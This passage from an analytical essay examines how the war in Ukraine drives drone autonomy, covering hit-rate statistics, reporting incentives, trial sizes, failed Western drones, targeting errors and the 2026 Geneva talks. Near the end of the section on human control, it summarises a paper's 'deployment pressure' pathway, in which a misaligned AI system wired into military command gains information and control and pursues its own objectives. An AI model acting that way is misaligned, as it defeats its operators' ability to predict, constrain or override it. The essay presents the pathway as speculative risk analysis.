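| Flights with complete video | 60 | 80 |
| Hits | 30 | 35 |
| Recorded hit rate | 50% | 44% |
| True hit rate | 30% | 35% |

The new radio produces five more hits, but a developer who relied on the recordings would go back to the old one.

This problem is especially awkward for terminal guidance, which matters most when jamming cuts the drone's link and, with it, the video. A second drone may film the explosion, but it can't record the images the guidance software was processing or why it lost the target. Developers' best recordings will therefore tend to come from flights on which a pilot could have steered the drone to its target by hand. A fully autonomous drone with no radio, as the V2U appears to be, sends back nothing. Fiber-optic drones send clear video until impact, so they could supply some of the missing close-range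 images, though not a record of how guidance software behaves under jamming.

Missing flights may also help explain why CSIS, drawing on interviews, put *highly skilled* pilots at 30 to 50%, the same range Makarchuk gave for most units. Neither source provides the records needed to check this.

In early 2026 Ukraine began to collect better records. Fedorov, then defense minister, said that the points scheme showed what each drone crew contributed but that this was "not enough", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches Mission Control drone system to digitize battlefield* (2026). In Mission Control, a new part of Delta, units record the type of drone, the launch coordinates and the task. The system replaced paper reports that could take a busy unit several hours, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*.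 The ministry says it deployed the system in two months, but RBC-Ukraine reports that development had taken almost two years.

If crews log every launch, including the failures, Ukraine could finally calculate its hit rate. Early figures suggest they weren't doing so yet. Units had filed just over 150,000 reports by early March, about five weeks after reporting began. At January's pace, Ukraine would have confirmed about 120,000 hits in that time, which would take 400,000 launches at a 30% hit rate. Either many flights were missing from the reports or one report could cover several flights.

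Even in a complete log, the recorded causes would need to be reliable. A pilott who loses the video feed may not know whether a jammer, a hill or a loose connector was responsible. If crews attribute every loss to jamming, developers will spend their time on radios when the fault is in the wiring.

Secrecy probably hides other failures. Companies encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it from a captured drone, which also makes it harder for other Ukrainian companies to learn from it. Some firms use the ministry's footage and also collect their own by working with units. The ministry's summary of who may join Avengers Labs covers ownership, location and sanctions but doesn't mention any duty to share data in return. Two companies could therefore each lose drones to the same weakness before discovering it.

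### What the points reward

The points scheme gives tired soldiers a reason to upload video, which is an advantage over asking them to fill in forms. It also influences which videos they upload, because they earn points for confirmed strikes but not for misses.

The Washington Post reports that each claimed strike needs at least two supporting videos. Analysts in Kyiv check thousands of strikes a day and award different amounts for hitting a target and destroying it. These checks should catch most invented claims, but if a drone blows up a convincing wooden howitzer, the analysts may confirm it as a real one. If that video enters the training set with the same label, the model will learn to classify decoys as artillery. If it enters the validation set, a model that correctly rejects the decoy will get a lower score.

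The ministry uses the points to influence which targets units attack. Killing a Russian soldier once earned 2 points, then 6, then 12. A destroyed tank was worth 40 when the BBC described the scheme in 2025. If that value hadn't changed, a tank would have gone from being worth 20 soldiers to just over three. The current values are secret.

Confirmed hits nearly doubled in 2026, from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June. Ukraine was also making more drones, and the total includes enemy drones shot down as well as strikes on the ground. The increase may reflect better software, but it could equally reflect more launches, more targets or more complete reporting.

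Some soldiers say the scheme rewards the wrong things. One, Dymytro, told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled. This is one soldier's account, and others who spoke to the BBC liked the scheme. But striking disabled vehicles would damage the data as well as waste drones. Five strikes on one wrecked tank produce five sets of nearly identical pictures. If some go into the training set and others into the validation set, the model will seem better at recognizing tanks than it is.

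In dev.ua's *We are creating a kind of "financial pyramid"*, Vitaliy Deynega, founder of the military charity Come Back Alive, objects more broadly that units now take their priorities from the table of points instead of from the commander, and that nobody earns points for preventing Russia from surrounding a town. A crew that keeps a supply road closed by watching it all week may have little to submit for points. Developers who judge demand by what units buy with their points will then learn most about the needs of the crews that destroy the most, and less about the needs of crews that watch, resupply or hold ground.

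The ministry has tried to correct this by adding rewards for reconnaissance more than 20 km beyond the front line and for deliveries by ground robots. It also now gives significantly more points for new ways of using technology, according to UNN's *In Ukraine the eBall system has been updated*. That should encourage crews to experiment, but if the points still depend on a confirmed result, crews will have little reason to report failed experiments.

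## What does tolerance for failure buy, and what does it cost?

Developers learn very little from a single failed launch, because a drone can miss for many reasons. They learn much more from a few hundred launches, and an army at war launches that many drones whether or not anyone is studying the results.

Suppose a maker has new guidance software that might raise the hit rate, meaning here the share of launches that strike their target, from 20% to 30%. In a small trial, luck alone could produce a difference that large. Statisticians usually want two safeguards against this. If the software makes no difference, the trial should have only a 5% chance of suggesting that it does (5% significance). If the improvement is real, the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The number of launches each version needs is then roughly

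n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates, and the 7.85 comes from the two safeguards. For hit rates of 20% and 30%, n is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 launches per version, so comparing the two versions takes about 580 launches.

The table compares a test range that flies ten drones a week with an army that launches 3,000 a day. The army's figure is conservative, since Ukraine confirmed more than 6,000 *hits* a day in June 2026.

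| Improvement in hit rate | Launches of each version | Test range | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 36 | 7 weeks | About half an hour |
| 20% to 30% | 290 | 58 weeks | About 5 hours |
| 20% to 25% | 1,090 | 4 years | 17 hours |
| 20% to 22% | 6,500 | 25 years | 4 days |

Testers on a range can detect a very large improvement in two months, so the scale of wartime use matters most for detecting small ones. Small improvements are worth finding because ten gains of two percentage points each would double a hit rate of 20%.

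Price matters as much as scale. Valery Churkin, a Ukrainian deputy defense minister, spoke of drones worth $500 in Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s MoD accepts for service over 100 units of latest military equipment*. At that price, 580 launches use $290,000 worth of drones. The same comparison with a $50,000 weapon would cost $29 million, more than most peacetime budgets would cover for one software update. In combat the launches cost nothing extra, because the crews would have attacked those targets anyway.

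### Why combat makes a poor experiment

The calculation assumes that versions are assigned to missions at random. At the front, commanders and crews choose the version, and they may well give new software to the best pilots first.

Suppose that good crews hit 35% of the time and the rest 15%, whichever software they use. If good crews fly 80% of the missions with the new version and 20% of those with the old one, the hit rate will be 31% for the new version and 19% for the old one. An update with no effect then appears to raise the hit rate by 12 percentage points. Thousands more launches would make everyone more confident in this result without correcting the error.

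Comparing this month with last month has a similar flaw, because the fog may have lifted or Russian crews may have changed their jamming frequencies in between. Launches also tend to fail together. If each crew flies 20 missions with one version and the results within a crew are mildly correlated (a coefficient of 0.1), the trial needs 2.9 times as many launches, or about 840 of each version instead of 290. An army can launch that many, but more launches don't correct a biased comparison, and missing records of failed flights bias the data further.

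Mixing both versions in the same crate, so that crews draw them at random, would solve much of the problem. A well-run range trial is another solution. In 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 tested automatic guidance from seven companies against moving ground targets, according to the ministry's announcement, *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The announcement also reports that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The range trial is probably more useful for choosing between products, because the tenfold rise could come entirely from crews launching more guided drones.

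### How Ukraine made failure cheaper

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence must approve, or "codify", a new weapon model before the armed forces can adopt it in the normal way. It codified 1,000 models in the first half of 2026, up from 659 a year earlier (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Since the beginning of the year, the Ministry of Defence has codified*, 2026). These included more than two new drone systems a day (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year*, 2026). The year's total later passed 1,500.

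A 2026 reform removed more of the checks. According to UNN's *Ministry of Defense changes approach to codification*, manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, and the ministry accepts their quality certificates for drones and front-line jammers without further state inspection. The manufacturer is solely responsible for quality. In practice, crews find the defects when they use the drones, so they can stop ordering a bad model only after some of them have flown it.

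Foreign companies can also test at the front. Euronews' *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine* (2025) describes a program in which allies hand over prototypes, Brave1 arranges battlefield trials, and the makers get a detailed report with suggested changes. Kohanets' *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* (2025) reports that 45 foreign companies applied within a month. Hrytseniuk, Brave1's head, said the companies would not have to wait months for a permit.

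According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine emerges as global battlefield lab for next generation drone warfare*, some of these trials take place on a proving ground in near-combat conditions. The advantage there comes from permission to test, realistic jamming and advice from experienced soldiers rather than from enemy fire. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* that most commercial firms in the United States had no access to test areas where they could refine products under realistic conditions.

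### Western drones that failed in Ukraine

The Kyiv Independent's *WSJ: Small US-made drones perform poorly in Ukraine* reports that an April 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation found Ukrainian soldiers considered small American drones expensive and glitchy. The investigation covered Skydio, the maker of the jamming-prone X2 and its tougher successor, the X10D. Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, acknowledged that American drones of every class had a poor reputation in Ukraine, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel.

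AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade attack drone, replied that the newspaper should have left it out of the article. In *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024), the company says that Ukraine was using thousands of its systems successfully under severe jamming, and points to strong demand. But demand is weak evidence of a high hit rate, especially when allies pay for the drones.

Anduril, another American company, sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025) cites four people who said the Ghost struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One of them said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that "everyone was having problems" with jamming at first. Prior said an updated model,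 the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and fixed the problems the company had learned about earlier that year.

Later failures had less to do with the enemy. A Ghost X spun out of control during a US Army exercise in Germany in January 2025 because of a rotor fault that Anduril says it has since fixed. Two Anduril Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in November, one of them diving 8,000 feet into the ground. Anduril called these isolated cases among hundreds of tests and described test failures as a natural and intentional part of development. That is a fair defense of failures on a test range, but it is weaker for a drone like the Altius, which Anduril had already described as battle-ready.

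The German company Helsing agreed in 2024 to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 attack drones and delivered about half. According to a Kyiv Post summary of a January 2026 Bloomberg report, a German defense ministry presentation said that 40% of the delivered drones, or around 800, were still in Ukraine's inventory. It also said that only 25% of the newer HX-2s launched in front-line tests, and that both models lacked the AI components they needed for terminal guidance, navigation and finding targets. Helsing said it was unaware of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, including the high rate of failed launches. The ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document.

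The German newspaper WELT then reported on a Ukrainian document in which the HX-2 hit its target in 5 of 14 cases, according to Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate*. Helsing pointed to hit rates near 100% in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Fourteen attempts are too few to tell whether the HX-2 did better or worse than an ordinary drone, since its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 60%. But they do show that the near-perfect results from the trials did not carry over to the front.

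Jamming was only part of the problem. The Ukrainian document also listed unstable video, limited target acquisition and awkward touch controls, and three of Bloomberg's sources attributed the failed launches to the catapult. Ordinary soldiers operating the system on a test range could probably have discovered a bad catapult within a few weeks, without a war.

The HX-2's reputation has since improved. In a US Army exercise in Lithuania, it kept working under heavy jamming that defeated an American reconnaissance drone, according to InternetUA, again summarizing WELT. Helsing says it substantially modernized the drone using combat experience. *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an industry source who said Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions by October 2026. Helsing also reported a "100% strike rate" from three weeks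 of tests in Portugal with satellite navigation jammed. The value of that figure depends on the number of launches. In a test of ten launches, a drone that hits 75% of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of hitting every target.

These cases fit the claim that combat exposes faults, which makers then correct. But almost all the evidence that the corrections worked comes from the companies, and each would have had reason to redesign a failing product anyway. Germany's own army took the slower route of holding trials before delivery. Two German attack drones passed live-fire trials in November 2026, a step towards first deliveries by the end of the year, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026).

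### Too many models

Quick approval leaves an army with many different kinds of equipment. UNN reports that Ukraine had 7 drone makers at the start of the invasion and has more than 500 now. Each model may need its own batteries, spare parts and training. Kostiuk and colleagues count mixed equipment among the handicaps Ukraine has had to offset with software.

Variety also removes the advantage in sample size. If 3,000 daily launches divide evenly among 500 models, each model flies six times a day. A maker comparing two versions of one model would then need 97 days, instead of five hours, to collect data from 580 launches. By then the enemy may have changed its jammers. Makers of the most popular models would collect data much faster, but a small company with a good idea might never get enough flights to prove that it works.

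### Mistaken targets

The harm from recognition errors depends heavily on where the drone is searching, so an error rate that a commander accepts in a trench line could be disastrous in a city. Suppose software recognizes 90% of military trucks and mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for them. On a road with 10 military trucks and 200 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 9 real targets and 10 false ones, so more than half of its attacks would be on civilians. Near the front, where most civilians have left, there might be 10 military trucks and 4 civilian vehicles. The same software would then make about one false identification for every 45 correct ones.

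*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports one such mistake, which Bondar described to Nover soon after writing her CSIS paper on Ukraine. Software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine.

Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an attack near Bakhmut about two years ago in which ten quadcopters flew with no link to a pilot. "Everything it sees will be killed," he told *New Scientist*, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. If his account is accurate, Ukraine had already tried a fully autonomous attack when CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield. But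 the account rests on his word alone, and CSIS could easily have missed a single trial. A drone programmed to kill everything it sees couldn't tell a fighting soldier from a medic or someone surrendering.

The table separates harm that somebody has documented from harm that people fear.

| Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A drone that picks its own target kills civilians | Ukrainian investigators' analysis of wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, where three people died |
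| Soldiers die in an attack that no person approved | One engineer's account |
| Software mistakes a soldier for an enemy | Bondar's account of a case in which nobody died |
| Software causes a death from friendly fire | Feared, with no known public case |
| A highly capable AI system escapes its operators' control in a war | Hypothetical |

The small number of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because armies rarely publish their mistakes and a drone with no radio link destroys most of the evidence when it explodes.

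Drones also cause harm without any recognition error. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Russian drone wounded two civilians in Romania in May 2026, days after Lithuania had described how Russia was steering Ukrainian drones into the territory of Ukraine's allies. Tolerance for failure thus puts people at risk in countries that never agreed to it.

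Fast approval leaves little time for legal review. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that adopts a new weapon has to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Approving a thousand models in half a year means approving between five and six a day. Most are probably variants that raise no new legal problem, such as a model with a bigger battery. But retraining software that selects targets can change what it attacks while the hardware and the name stay the same, so a review done in January may be little help in judging the version used in June.

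### Does war wear down human control?

The argument that war leads to more autonomy starts from pressures this war has already produced. Jamming, the shortage of pilots and the time needed to approve each target all push armies to leave more to the software. Armies can give up human control this way without anyone deciding to, because a side that delays risks losing to one that doesn't, and going back is hard once an army has organized itself around the faster method.

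Formal approval may not prevent it. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a "human in the loop" is an illusion, because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. He presented this as an argument rather than a measured result, but it could be tested by slipping known errors into the suggestions during training and recording how many the operators reject.

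*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) extends the worry to far more capable AI. It examines whether wars other than those between great powers, including wars between a great power and a smaller country, make a loss of control more likely. Loss of control here means that AI systems pursue objectives their operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override.

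In their "deployment pressure" pathway, war makes delay more harmful. If making an AI system safe means giving up speed, capability or autonomy, a government at war has a stronger incentive to cut back on safety work. It may then connect a misaligned system (one whose objectives differ from what people intended) to military command, logistics or intelligence, where the system could gain information and control and use them to pursue its objectives.

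Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative of their three subjects and decline to put numbers on it. They describe this pathway as "plausible but highly conditional". It requires that safety slows a system down, that leaders fear defeat more than misalignment, and that the countries involved have access to such powerful AI. Even then, they are unsure whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition between AI developers already creates.

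Ukraine's experience is relevant mainly to the first step. Both armies field immature equipment sooner than they would in peacetime, and despite civilian casualties, Russia has probably kept using a drone that selects its own targets. The later steps concern systems with hidden objectives. A small vision model that recognizes trucks has no plans of its own, so its mistakes are evidence only about unreliable software.

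Kempkey and colleagues also give the main counterargument, that war may make commanders more cautious because a weapon that fails unpredictably can lose a battle. Bondar's interviews support this. Every branch of the Ukrainian military she had spoken with said it did not trust the technology enough to remove people, for reasons of safety more than ethics. Ukraine's defense ministry says a human still decides whether to strike, and UNITED24 Media reports that the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation. Kostiuk and colleagues found that people kept control of lethal decisions and that users put reliability, speed and cost ahead of full automation.

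This is good evidence about the present, but caution based on high error rates will weaken as the software improves. If false identifications became as rare as a tired pilot's mistakes, a commander who kept people involved only for safety would have little reason to continue. Bondar also said that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, so there may be no firm legal requirement to keep people involved.

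Many Ukrainians would reply that survival justifies the risk. Bondar told Nover that ethical questions were not Ukraine's first priority because it needed effective weapons against the invader, and called this "almost an official position". Even Hoskins accepts that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. The argument is strong where the risk falls on Ukrainian soldiers, who may die if a weapon arrives a year late. It is weaker where the risk falls on bystanders in other countries, and it does not apply to Russia, which started the war and could end it without endangering its own survival.

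### The agreement in Geneva

On November 21, 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on lethal autonomous weapons, with a 2028 deadline, but left open whether the rules would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed them. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from major arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

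Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. If a new drone takes about three months to develop, Ukraine and Russia could each go through eight generations before the deadline. A rule about what a person must decide before an attack could last much longer than one about particular hardware, which would be out of date by the time it was adopted.

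The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 countries that have ratified it make decisions by consensus, so any one of them, including Russia, can block a text.

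## Is combat the cause, or would the autonomy have come anyway?

Drones in Ukraine have become more autonomous since 2022, but over the same years cameras, chips and vision software got better and cheaper everywhere. Working out what combat added means comparing the record with the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the war. Nobody can observe that, so the nearest substitutes are countries that built autonomy in peacetime and wars that differed from Ukraine's.

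Kempkey and colleagues judge it "close to certain" that wars like this one speed the development and spread of military AI. They note that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange battlefield lessons, that combat-tested systems are spreading, and that several countries are spending more on autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that military AI is spreading, but it doesn't show how much of the spread the war caused. They also write that the war cut development cycles from years to months. That compares Ukraine with older military programs, and a cheap quadcopter would take less time to develop than a missile even in peacetime. The useful comparison is with the same years without the war.

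They are confident about the direction of the effect but don't say how large it is, so their claim would be true even if the war had brought a new ability forward by only a month. They also concede that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war.

Estimating the size of the war's effect is harder, partly because countries at peace learn from countries at war. CSIS found that the range at which Ukrainian software recognized targets rose from 300 meters to an average of 1 km in combat. Suppose the range in a country at peace rose from 300 to 700 meters over the same period. The war would then seem to account for 300 meters of Ukraine's 700-meter gain. But if half of the peaceful country's 400-meter gain came from Ukrainian experience, it would have reached only 500 meters alone, and the war's contribution would be 500 meters. Ignoring this borrowing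 therefore underestimates the war's effect. Ignoring other differences can overestimate it. If Ukraine also spent more money on the problem, the extra spending would explain some of those 500 meters.

### What existed before the invasion

Almost every part of a terminal guidance kit came from civilian technology. The vision models descend from open-source research such as YOLO, a fast object detector that Joseph Redmon and colleagues first published in 2015. Redmon left computer vision research in 2020, partly over its military uses. In 2016 the Chinese company DJI began selling a camera drone, the Phantom 4, that could follow a person the user tapped on the screen. A terminal guidance kit does much the same thing, except that it steers the drone into the target.

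The computers have a similar history. Nvidia launched its Jetson line in 2014 for robots and other machines that process images on board. Russia's Lancet carries a Jetson, according to Kempkey and colleagues. In December 2024 Nvidia cut the price of one Jetson developer kit from $499 to $249, which made it easier to build civilian robots as well as attack drones. The Ukrainian firm ZIR uses ArduPilot, free software that hobbyists started in the late 2000s, for its autopilot. Zvook, the microphone network, got its AI from Respeecher, a startup that made synthetic voices for Hollywood before the war, according to CSIS.

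China supplied much of the hardware. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones are Chinese. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an account of an American drone program they both helped run, Hicks and Sherman write that DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their components. Photographers and hobbyists paid for that industry, and both armies in Ukraine then used its drones and parts.

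The table sets some abilities that people associate with this war beside earlier examples.

| Ability | Earlier example | What changed in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a marked object | DJI Phantom 4, 2016 | Software steers into the object, for $50 to $100 a module |
| Navigate by matching the ground to stored images | Tomahawk cruise missile, 1980s | Drones cheap enough to lose can do it |
| Find and attack a target with no radio link | Israel's Harpy, 1990s, against radars | Small Russian drones probably do it by camera |
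| Fly in a large coordinated group | 103 American Perdix drones, 2016 | Little so far |
| Retrain models on shared combat footage | Nothing comparable in scale | More than 100 companies use one government data center |

The Harpy in the third row is an imperfect precedent because it homes in on radar signals, which are far easier to recognize than a truck in a camera picture. A closer precedent is the Turkish Kargu-2, a quadcopter with onboard target recognition. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used it the year before, and said its makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drone had picked a victim by itself. Still, a Turkish company was already offering many of the capabilities the V2U is thought to have, even though Turkey wasn't fighting a jamming war on the scale of Ukraine's.

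So the war's main novelties are low prices, large numbers and the system for retraining. That doesn't make the war unimportant. DJI's consumer drones had been able to track a cyclist selected on a screen for about seven years before Ukrainian crews began to use terminal guidance in any quantity. The parts had been on sale all that time, but no army had put them together on a cheap attack drone and bought tens of thousands.

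### American programs away from the battlefield

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator Initiative, which planned to field "multiple thousands" of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, mainly to deter China. Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, describe the urgency as real but "outside of the wartime dynamics" that usually provide the motive and the money. The program cost about $1 billion over two years.

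The program seems to have missed its deadline. Several current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that the military had received hundreds of systems, and The Washington Times (2025) reached the same conclusion while noting that the exact number is classified. Hicks and Sherman, who both left the Pentagon in January 2025, quote a former official who said thousands more were on contract by that June. They write that they can't say whether the program later met its goal.

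This is weaker evidence that autonomy needs a war than it first seems, because the known obstacles had little to do with a lack of combat feedback. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025. The program also bought expensive weapons. Responsible Statecraft puts the Switchblade 600 attack drone at well over $100,000, while some Ukrainian drones cost $300. The Switchblade flies farther and carries a better warhead, so it isn't interchangeable with a cheaper drone, but its price sharply limits how many a program can field. A billion dollars would buy 10,000 drones at $100,000 each, or about 470,000 at the $2,125 that the US Marine Corps paid for an FPV drone from the California company Neros.

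War doesn't automatically remove such obstacles either. Hicks and Sherman recall that Robert Gates, defense secretary during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predator and Reaper drones belonged in the service's future. Gates did get thousands of mine-resistant trucks to the troops quickly, but the trucks used only proven technology, so the war sped up purchasing and did little for invention.

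The Pentagon's next attempt, the Drone Dominance Program, tries to recreate some combat conditions on a test range. Soldiers fly the competing drones in contests called Gauntlets, and the government orders from the winners. Owen West, who directs the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate that the winning firms revise their drones with test units "in weekly or monthly cycles". People quote similar intervals for Ukraine.

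The first Gauntlet began in February 2026 and the second took place that summer. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that only 24% of drones reached 10 km in the first contest, while all 11 models that attempted long distances in the second reached 15 km. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the second contest had a separate category for long-range drones and the 24% seems to cover every kind. Flying farther also doesn't show that a drone is more autonomous. But two companies that won no orders in March, Swarm Defense Technologies and XTEND Reality, were among the leaders by September, so firms did improve within six months outside combat. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the organizers also planned to add jamming and GPS denial to the second contest. If they did, the contest also roughly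 simulated an opponent.

The program has been slower to deliver drones. By August 25, over five months after the first contest ended, the winners had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the order tracker, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. At the rate Zelensky gave in July, Ukraine makes that many in about 12 hours. The article attributes the delay to a shortage of the non-Chinese parts that US law requires, which combat experience wouldn't solve.

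Drone Dominance isn't a clear example of a peacetime program. The United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, the month the first contest began, and much of the program comes from Ukraine. The British firm Skycutter won the first contest with a drone it had developed with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, and redesigned without Chinese parts, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Neros, which came second, had sent prototypes to Ukraine in September 2023 and changed its design after combat tests, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1*. Perennial Autonomy, which led the long-range category in the second contest, is linked to Swift Beat and supplies the Bumblebee and the Hornet. At least three of the top five in that category had experience from the war in Ukraine.

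Uncrewed jets are a better comparison because their development has depended less on the war in Ukraine. The US Air Force's *collaborative combat aircraft* are meant to fly alongside fighters, with software flying them under a person's orders. The research began before the invasion. In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023 software flew a modified F-16 in real dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots aboard. No autonomous flying known from Ukraine is as difficult.

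The jets are only now entering production. In June, the Air Force awarded the first contracts for the aircraft and for what it calls mission autonomy software (D'Urso, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*). Anduril and General Atomics will build the jets, and six other companies are competing to supply the software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). The Air Force wants at least 500 jets by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*). In a test, one of the two models, the YFQ-42, launched an air-to-air missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The test shows that the jet can carry and release the weapon, but not that software chose the target.

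An air force can therefore develop a high level of autonomy without testing it in combat, but it took six years to get from the first simulated dogfights to the first production contracts. Some of that delay arose because a jet lost in testing is far more expensive to replace than the $500 drones Ukrainian crews fly.

### China's swarms

China has not fought a large war since 1979, but it has the world's biggest drone industry. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 fixed-wing drones as a swarm, and in 2020 it tested a swarm launched from tubes on a truck. In May 2022 Xin Zhou and colleagues at Zhejiang University described in *Science Robotics* how ten palm-sized drones had flown through a dense bamboo forest. The drones avoided the stems and one another using only onboard cameras and computers, without GPS. The paper came out less than three months after Russia's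 invasion of Ukraine, so the war can't have contributed much to the research.

Three years later CSIS found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine. Countries at peace were therefore ahead on swarming, but only in demonstrations. Nobody jammed the drones' communications or shot at them as they flew through the bamboo, and the researchers could repeat a flight until it worked. Nobody outside China knows whether a Chinese swarm would survive a Russian or American jammer, and people in China may not know either.

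At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed several types of uncrewed combat aircraft, some of them apparently meant to fly beside fighters. It doesn't publish how many are in service or which functions their software can handle. China has been learning from the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues include it in the group that exchanges battlefield lessons, and its manufacturers can see what both armies order. Chinese work from before 2022 is therefore better evidence about whether autonomy would have come without the war than anything shown at the parade.

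### Wars with less jamming

If an adaptive enemy is what drives autonomy, wars without one should have produced less of it.

| War | Length | Jamming of drones | Balance | What became more autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donbas, 2014–2022 | 8 years | Frequent | Static front | Very little |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | 44 days | Limited | Azerbaijan dominated the air | Very little |
| Gaza, from 2023 | 2 years of heavy fighting | Little from Hamas | Very one-sided | Software that proposes targets |
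| Iran, 2026 | Months | Mostly of satellite navigation | The US and Israel dominated the air | Little that is public |
| Ukraine, from 2022 | Nearly 5 years | Intense and changing | Fairly even | Terminal guidance, navigation and some target selection |

In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan destroyed Armenian tanks and air defenses with Turkish Bayraktar TB2s, which pilots fly remotely, and Israeli Harops, which circle until an operator approves an attack. It also sent old, unmanned crop-dusting biplanes over the front to make Armenian air defenses reveal themselves. Azerbaijan had bought its main drones abroad before the fighting, and they worked well enough that it didn't need to automate the pilot's job. The war also lasted only 44 days, which is too short for an adaptation cycle of several months.

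In the 2026 Iran war, too, the best-known new American drone was ready beforehand, so the war can't have caused its development. The LUCAS is a cheap one-way attack drone that American engineers modeled on the Shahed. The US military already had a squadron of them in the Middle East in November 2025, as a photograph in Hicks and Sherman's article shows, and first used them in combat when the war began in February. Russia's use of the Shahed against Ukraine probably contributed to the LUCAS's development, which is another case of borrowing.

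In Gaza, by contrast, automation advanced in target selection. Israel controlled the air and Hamas could do little to jam its drones, so pilots rarely needed software to deal with link problems. But Israel did not have enough targets to bomb at the pace it chose. The Gospel system proposed buildings to strike, and another system, Lavender, rated people by how likely they were to be militants. Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

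By Abraham's account, the war changed the rules for using the software more than it changed the software itself. The Gospel was already in use in the 2021 fighting, when it produced 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, according to Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military. Officers told Abraham that the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants even by the system's own standard. This fits the third proposed mechanism, tolerance for failure, but not adversarial pressure, because no opponent could fight back against the system.

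These cases are consistent with the idea that jamming leads to more autonomy on the drone. But the war in Ukraine is longer and more evenly matched than the three recent wars, as well as more heavily jammed, and any of these differences could explain the autonomy.

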